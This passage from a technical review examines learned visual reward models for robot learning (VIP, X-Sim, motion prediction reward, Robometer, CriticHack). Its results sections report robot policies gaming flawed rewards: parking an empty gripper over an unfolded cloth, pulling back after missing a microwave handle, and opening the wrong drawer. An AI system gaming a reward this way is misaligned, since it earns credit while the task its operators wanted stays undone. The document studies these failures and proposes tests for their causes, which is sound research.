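| Original images | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Hand or grabber removed | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Removed, with a dot for its position | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

This tests the effect of appearance fairly directly, because a person was still moving the grabber. Removing the hand improved the predictions, so its unfamiliar replacement did more harm than losing the information. The models could evidently judge much of the progress from the furniture. The dot's extra 0.009 is too small to mean much with 25 recordings, and frame order is only a rough measure of progress.

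The hand's position should matter most before it touches anything, because the rest of the scene stays the same while the hand reaches for an object such as a drawer. If the hand is painted out, every frame of the reach looks alike and gets no reward.

Chang and colleagues also used the three models to reward a real robot for opening a drawer. The robot chose only how far to extend its arm before gripping and pulling back, and its reward came from one image at the grasp and one after the pull. The model with the dot led to more successful attempts than either of the other two. But the robot did not have to learn an approach path, and painting out the hand took 13.6 seconds per image, too slow for a robot that needs a reward at every step as it moves.

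The reward also suffers if the software meant to erase the robot from the video leaves parts of it visible. *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild* (2022) describes WHIRL, a system that compares people and robots using a measure designed to ignore the body. WHIRL learned 20 real tasks, from turning on a tap to folding a shirt. But *VIEW* (2024) reports trouble reproducing WHIRL's reward. The editing software failed to remove the robot completely from several frames, even after further training on 400 pictures of that robot. Different attempts received such similar rewards that the arm often got stuck far from the object, so the VIEW team switched to a reward based on the object's location.

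Some methods hide the body but keep its position. Ag2x2, from Wang and colleagues, applies time-contrastive training to EPIC-KITCHENS frames without hands but keeps the hands' coordinates, so that a two-armed robot can still learn how the hands work together. A cruder method, in *Giving Robots a Hand* (2023), uses a camera strapped to the person's forearm and blacks out the top 36 of 100 rows of pixels in both human and robot images. That method trains robots by imitation, so it doesn't show how blacking out those rows would affect a reward.

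### Rewarding the object's movement

Object-centered rewards leave the body out of the score and track what happens to the things it handles. Verghese and Atkeson's motion-based reward is one example. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, use the measured position and rotation of each object in a human video. They rebuild the scene in a simulator, where a robot practices moving the objects through the same series of positions. The main part of its reward is proportional to

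−d_pos(goal, current) − d_rot(goal, current)

where the two distances measure how far the objects are from their next target position and rotation. Once the robot reaches a target, the next one replaces it, so the robot can work at its own pace. It can also grip an object wherever suits it.

This reward gives no signal until the robot reaches the object, and neither does a video with the hand painted out. Dan and colleagues therefore add a reward for bringing the gripper close to the object. The added reward uses no information about how the person approached it.

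On five real tasks, X-Sim made about 30% more progress on average than two methods that copy the hand, using one human video per task and ten attempts per method. The first method blacked out the hand in the human images and the arm in the robot's, and the robot rarely got further than approaching the object. The second repeated the hand's path relative to the object. It worked well in the kitchen tasks, where the robot could move much as the person had, but broke down in the tabletop tasks, where it couldn't.

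The comparison shows that copying a human path can fail even when the robot has the object's location. But the robots that copied the hand had no practice in simulation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of X-Sim's advantage came from its reward.

X-Sim removes the human body from the reward but keeps the way the human moved the object. If the person lifted a bottle high over an empty table, the robot has to lift it through the same positions, even if sliding it would be easier. The five pens would again be a problem, because a gripper that holds one at a time can't match a target that shows all five in midair.

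Besides ordinary video, the method needs depth measurements, a 3D scan of the scene and a model of each object. It also handles only rigid objects, which excludes microwave doors and towels, two of the main test cases for VIP.

### When the grip matters

Two robots can move a cup along the same path, one holding the handle and the other with its fingers in the coffee. A reward based only on the cup's position and rotation gives them the same score. It leaves out people's habit of keeping their fingers out of the drink, which a reward learned from whole images might have picked up.

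Several recent systems for robot hands therefore restore some information about contact. *HandMimicX* (2026) rewards the hand for approaching the object, touching it with the intended parts of the hand, and matching the finger positions in the human demonstration. The last reward reintroduces information about the human body by design. This makes sense for a robot hand with 20 joints, but a two-fingered gripper has no obvious equivalent of those finger positions.

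An experiment in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) shows why rewarding object movement alone may not be enough. Robot hands learned to grasp five objects, with five training runs for each. Without the reward for making the object follow its intended path, the hands needed far more practice. Without the contact reward, training became unstable and fewer grasps succeeded.

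Contact rewards still can't recover the force of a person's grip, because video doesn't record it. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot following a feasible path can lose its grip on an object for this reason. X-Sim uses its simulator's default mass and friction, so a grip that earns full reward in simulation may be too weak for the real bottle.

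## What do robots trained on these rewards do?

In one of Verghese and Atkeson's experiments, a robot that used VIP's reward to practice folding a cloth learned to move its gripper straight to where the fold should end and stop there, without picking up the cloth. Other robots in the same study practiced with a reward that Verghese and Atkeson designed, and they got better at folding.

### Rewarding the motion of the object

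Verghese and Atkeson's method, motion prediction reward, needs a separate model for each task. For opening a microwave, they collected clips with matching labels from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS. Existing software outlined the microwave in each frame and tracked a 32 by 32 grid of points through the clip. They then subtracted the average movement of the background points, which removes much of the head-worn camera's motion.

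The model receives two consecutive frames, the current positions of the points, and the fraction of the clip that has passed. It learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. Verghese and Atkeson dropped frames in which no point moved by at least half a pixel, so a completely still pause doesn't enter the training.

When the robot practices, the software follows points on the real microwave. Let Δp be a point's predicted movement from one frame to the next, and Δq its observed movement. The reward for the step is

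r = Σ max( (Δp · Δq) / (‖Δp‖ ‖Δq‖), 0 )

where the sum runs over the points on the object. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, and the maximum turns negative values into 0. Verghese and Atkeson write the reward as a sum but also state that it lies between 0 and 1, so they presumably average over the points.

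Suppose the model predicts that three points on the door will move left. One moves left, one moves in a direction 60 degrees from left, and one moves right. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the reward is 0.5.

In early tests, robots kept handling the object instead of finishing the task, because this reward is never negative and finishing ended the episode. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, so a step that matches the prediction perfectly earns 0 and any other step earns a negative reward.

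Like other rewards based on object movement, this one gives the robot no guidance while it reaches for the handle, so the robot has to learn the reach from demonstrations.

### Nine runs with each reward

In the hardware tests, a Franka arm had to open a microwave, fold a square cloth into a triangle, and use a folded towel to wipe coffee grounds off a counter into a bin. For each task, a person steered the arm through 10 demonstrations, and Verghese and Atkeson trained a base policy to imitate them. They then froze this policy and used reinforcement learning only to add limited corrections to its actions. Half of the data for each update came from the demonstrations.

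Verghese and Atkeson did three runs per task with each reward. They limited each run to 100 practice episodes, which took between an hour and an hour and a half, and tested each final policy 20 times.

| Task | Base policy | Motion prediction reward | VIP's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 45% | 76.7 ± 20.8% | 23.3 ± 32.1% |
| Fold the cloth | 45% | 73.3 ± 7.6% | 8.3 ± 14.4% |
| Wipe the counter | 40% | 56.7 ± 12.6% | 21.7 ± 10.4% |

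An hour of practice with VIP's reward left the robot worse, on average, than no practice at all.

If the spreads in the table are standard deviations across runs, we can work out the success rates of the individual runs. Each run had 20 tests, so its success rate must be a multiple of 5%, and only one set of three rates fits each average and spread.

| Task | Runs with motion prediction reward | Runs with VIP's reward |
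|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 60%, 70%, 100% | 0%, 10%, 60% |
| Fold the cloth | 65%, 75%, 80% | 0%, 0%, 25% |
| Wipe the counter | 45%, 55%, 70% | 10%, 25%, 30% |

All nine runs with motion prediction reward finished above the base policy, and eight of the nine with VIP's reward finished below it. The exception was a microwave run that reached 60%. Success rates were also unstable during practice. With VIP's reward, microwave runs improved for stretches and then lost those gains just as quickly.

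With only three runs per reward, one of two equally good rewards would still take the top three places out of six by luck in one task out of ten. But the difference is in the same direction in all three tasks, so luck is unlikely to explain it overall. The size of each gain over the base policy is less certain, because Verghese and Atkeson measured the base policy in only 20 attempts. It succeeded in 9, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

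### A better result in simulation

VIP's results were much better in the simulated kitchen, where Verghese and Atkeson did eight runs per reward. VIP was competitive on the cabinet task but not on the microwave task. They conclude that practicing much longer in simulation let the robots overcome the errors in VIP's reward.

However, the two experiments report success differently. The simulation curves show each run's best policy so far, so they cannot fall if a robot improves and then gets worse. The hardware results come from the last policy, even if an earlier one did better. Some of VIP's apparent recovery in simulation could therefore come from the scoring.

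Verghese and Atkeson also tried *RoboReward*'s 8-billion-parameter model, which grades only whole attempts, on the simulated microwave. It helped more than a reward for success alone but less than any of the rewards given at every step, including VIP's. At least in this task, using a newer and much larger model did not make up for giving less frequent feedback.

### The parked arm and the empty pull

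The goal image for folding the cloth showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. To fold the cloth, the robot had to grasp one corner, lift it and bring it to the opposite corner. In one run it learned to skip the grasp and go directly to the opposite corner. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that VIP's reward depended on the robot's position instead of the fold.

Suppose, for example, that the embedding distance to the goal image is 6 at the start, and that moving the gripper to its final position reduces it to 1 even if the cloth stays flat. The robot then earns a reward of 5 for moving the gripper and 6 for completing the fold. Folding still earns more, but it requires a grasp that often fails, and the robot may first have to move the gripper away from its final position. In 100 attempts, the robot can easily learn to move the gripper there and leave the cloth flat.

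Something similar happened with the robot that missed the microwave handle, pulled anyway, and still earned some of VIP's reward. The learning algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates stayed moderately high after the miss when the robot had practiced with VIP's reward, but dropped when it had practiced with motion prediction reward, because the microwave hadn't moved. Verghese and Atkeson believe the mistakenly high estimates probably caused the robots to forget what they had learned. They plotted only one failed episode, which shows that the error occurs but not how often.

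Neither behavior is a human habit. People in kitchen videos don't hold a hand over an unfolded cloth and consider the job done. If the filmed people contributed to these failures, they did so less directly, because the encoder trained on their videos didn't learn well enough which parts of an image matter.

### Robots that tried again

Ma and colleagues saw much more sensible behavior in 2022, when robots trained by reward-weighted regression sometimes retried tasks with a towel or a drawer. When these robots failed to put the toy melon on the plate, they had still managed to grip it. With the other methods, the robot failed before gripping the melon and often pushed it against the edge of the plate.

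With the same encoder, one robot retried a towel and another ignored a cloth, probably because they learned in different ways. The first learned by reward-weighted regression on demonstrations, none of which showed an empty gripper moving to the end of a fold, so it had no such action to copy. The robots in the later study could try that action, and VIP rewarded them for it.

The towel demonstrations also would not have revealed whether VIP's reward was tracking the arm instead of the towel. The gripper reached its final position only when it was carrying the towel, so a reward based on the gripper alone would still have risen at about the right times. Success at folding the towel therefore doesn't show that the reward responded to the towel. The drawer task is somewhat better evidence because its recordings included failures.

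Retrying may not require much understanding of the task either. If the robot misses the towel, the camera image still looks like the recorded images that were followed by a grasp. Weighting could make the robot grasp more reliably at that point by emphasizing the steps that mattered. Ma and colleagues saw retries only with VIP's reward and not with R3M's, but they describe selected videos and give no counts. R3M's policy also failed every towel attempt, so there were few chances to see it recover.

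### What could make a failure look like progress?

The pace of the people filmed is the least convincing explanation for the parked arm. A hesitation lowers the values of the frames before it, but the parked arm's value was too high. Pace may still have caused other errors. Huey and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that uneven timing can spoil rewards that match or count frames, and it could have contributed to the biases in VIP's reward for the simulated microwave.

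In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, VIP's score rose when the robot made the motion of opening a window in midair, even though VIP had trained only on videos of the same kind of robot. Such an error can therefore occur without human footage, which also counts against explaining it by people's pace, including their hesitations, or by the difference between human and robot bodies. However, this is a single hand-picked example.

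Liu and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of this failed attempt next to those of successful ones. VIP did not clearly separate the failure from the successes. They attribute this partly to VIP's dependence on a goal image, since the embedding becomes less informative when the robot is far from the goal.

The body gap could still have made the problem worse on the real arm. But the robot that parked its gripper did so at the position shown in the goal image, so the encoder must have registered the gripper's position fairly well. If the unfamiliar body caused the problem, the encoder must have given the gripper too much weight.

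Training only on successes is a more plausible cause, because the encoder never has to learn whether the motion or its result counts. Robometer, the reward model that Huang and colleagues compared with RynnValue, addresses this problem by learning from comparisons that include failed attempts and videos played backward. *Robometer* (2026) explains this choice by noting that a robot in training often fails in ways that a collection of demonstrations doesn't include.

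Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters as well as the footage. Their own reward, TimeRewarder, also learned only from successes, but it trained on pairs of frames in both forward and backward order. When they removed the backward pairs, robots succeeded much less often at pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a ball in a basket, because the model scored failed grasps as partial successes. Adding backward pairs to PROGRESSOR, another reward based on time, helped robots close a window and open a drawer, but they remained far behind those trained with TimeRewarder on the kettle and ball tasks. Playing successes backward can therefore substitute for footage of failures in some tasks, but not in all of them.

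Training on real failures doesn't solve the whole problem either. Liang and colleagues describe VLAC-Cut, a model trained on attempts that include failures, setbacks and recoveries. It detected lost progress better than any other specialized single-camera model, but it recognized few cases in which a robot undid something it had already achieved. They consider it an open question what kind of label each type of failure needs.

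Visual similarity is the simplest explanation for both failures. A gripper in its final position makes the picture look more like the goal image, whether or not the cloth is folded. An arm that has pulled back from a closed microwave may look much like one that has just opened the door. This explanation is compatible with the previous one, because training on successes does little to teach the encoder to discount the resemblance.

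General models trained on robot data make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* describes an attempt in which a robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. A Google model designed for robotics gave the attempt 5 out of 5, but gave only 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer. These models don't measure distance to a goal image, so removing the goal image from VIP's method might not remove the problem.

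VIP's reward measures more than similarity, though. In the 2022 planning tests, it was a much better guide than encoders trained on still images. The encoder had learned something useful about progress, but apparently not enough to avoid rewarding a gripper that was in the right place but empty.

### Why motion prediction won

Motion prediction reward differs from VIP in several ways, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. It doesn't count frames, mostly ignores the body, and gives reward only when the object moves. Any one of these differences could have kept the empty pull from being rewarded.

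Verghese and Atkeson's reward also uses information that VIP lacks, because each model was trained on clips of a single task and they told the software which object to follow. They acknowledge this difference and would like to build a version for many tasks. They also subtracted 1 from their own reward after early tests, but describe no such adjustment to VIP's.

VIP also performed worse than TimeRewarder after VIP was trained on videos of the exact task the robot would practice, so its generality is probably not the whole explanation.

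Knowing which object to follow helped motion prediction. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the object outlines and had the model predict the motion of every point in the scene, the reward was much noisier and the robot took longer to learn to open the simulated microwave. But removing the outlines also removed the correction for the head-worn camera, and the new model fitted its training videos too closely, so the worse results had at least two causes.

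A fairer comparison would train a model with VIP's loss on the same clips and show it only the outlined object. If VIP then matched motion prediction, its loss would not explain the original gap. If it still fell behind, the frame counts or the use of distance to a goal image would become more likely explanations.

### Changing only the reward

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to establish that a reward caused a particular failure. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Every policy started from the same point and practiced for the same time with the same algorithm, so only the reward differed. One group of policies practiced with the simulator's own measure of task completion, which can't mistake one drawer for another.

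Before practice, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and opened the upper drawer further instead. The table shows the changes after practice, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |

With both learned rewards, the robot got better at the task but also became more likely to do the wrong one, which the success rate alone would not have shown. When Luo and colleagues moved the policies to a real arm, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts after practice with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after practice with the simulator's measure.

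By their explanation, the robot can come to open the wrong drawer more often even if the reward doesn't prefer that outcome. If practice keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is higher than the average over all the attempts it could replace. Robometer gave 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 to the average attempt. Both outcomes scored well above average, so both became more common, replacing attempts in which the robot achieved very little.

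The same calculation could test VIP's reward without any more practice. Suppose the base policy makes 100 attempts at the microwave:

| Outcome | Attempts | Average VIP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 45 | 5 |
| Misses the handle but pulls back | 20 | 4 |
| Never gets close | 35 | 0.5 |

The overall average is 3.2, so practice should at first increase both empty pulls and open doors. If empty pulls earned only 2, the average would be 2.8 and empty pulls should become rarer. These rewards are invented, but measuring the real ones would require only a recording of the base policy's attempts, a person to label them, and VIP's encoder. Luo and colleagues' version of this check was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

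Some of the smaller tests used LIV, which learned from the human videos in EPIC-KITCHENS. In these tests, practice could change only which of a few fixed random noise patterns the robot's policy started from. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 runs, including some with LIV's reward. A reward trained on human video can therefore have this problem, but human video isn't necessarily the cause, since Robometer had the problem too.

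Luo and colleagues also found a way to remove the false reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Practice with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

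A similar method could test whether the arm's position causes the false reward in VIP. After an attempt, a simulator could put the arm in the same neutral position in both the final image and the goal image, leave the cloth or door as it was, and recompute the distance. If an empty pull then received no reward, the arm's position would be the cause; otherwise, the error would have to come from elsewhere in the image.

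The role of the robot's body is even easier to test, because the test needs only a camera and a person. The person could reach for the microwave, deliberately miss the handle and pull back, with a goal image that shows their own hand beside the open door. If VIP rewarded this attempt as much as the robot's, the gripper's unfamiliar appearance could not be the main cause of the robot's reward.

Testing how the pace of the clips or the lack of failed attempts affects the robots requires training new encoders. One could learn from the original clips, another from the same clips with the pauses cut out, and a third from the original clips plus failed attempts labeled with what the person was trying to do. The third would need a change to VIP's loss, which would otherwise treat the end of each failed attempt as the goal. Robots starting from the same base policy could then practice folding the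 cloth with each reward, and researchers could count how often each robot holds its gripper still over an unfolded cloth.
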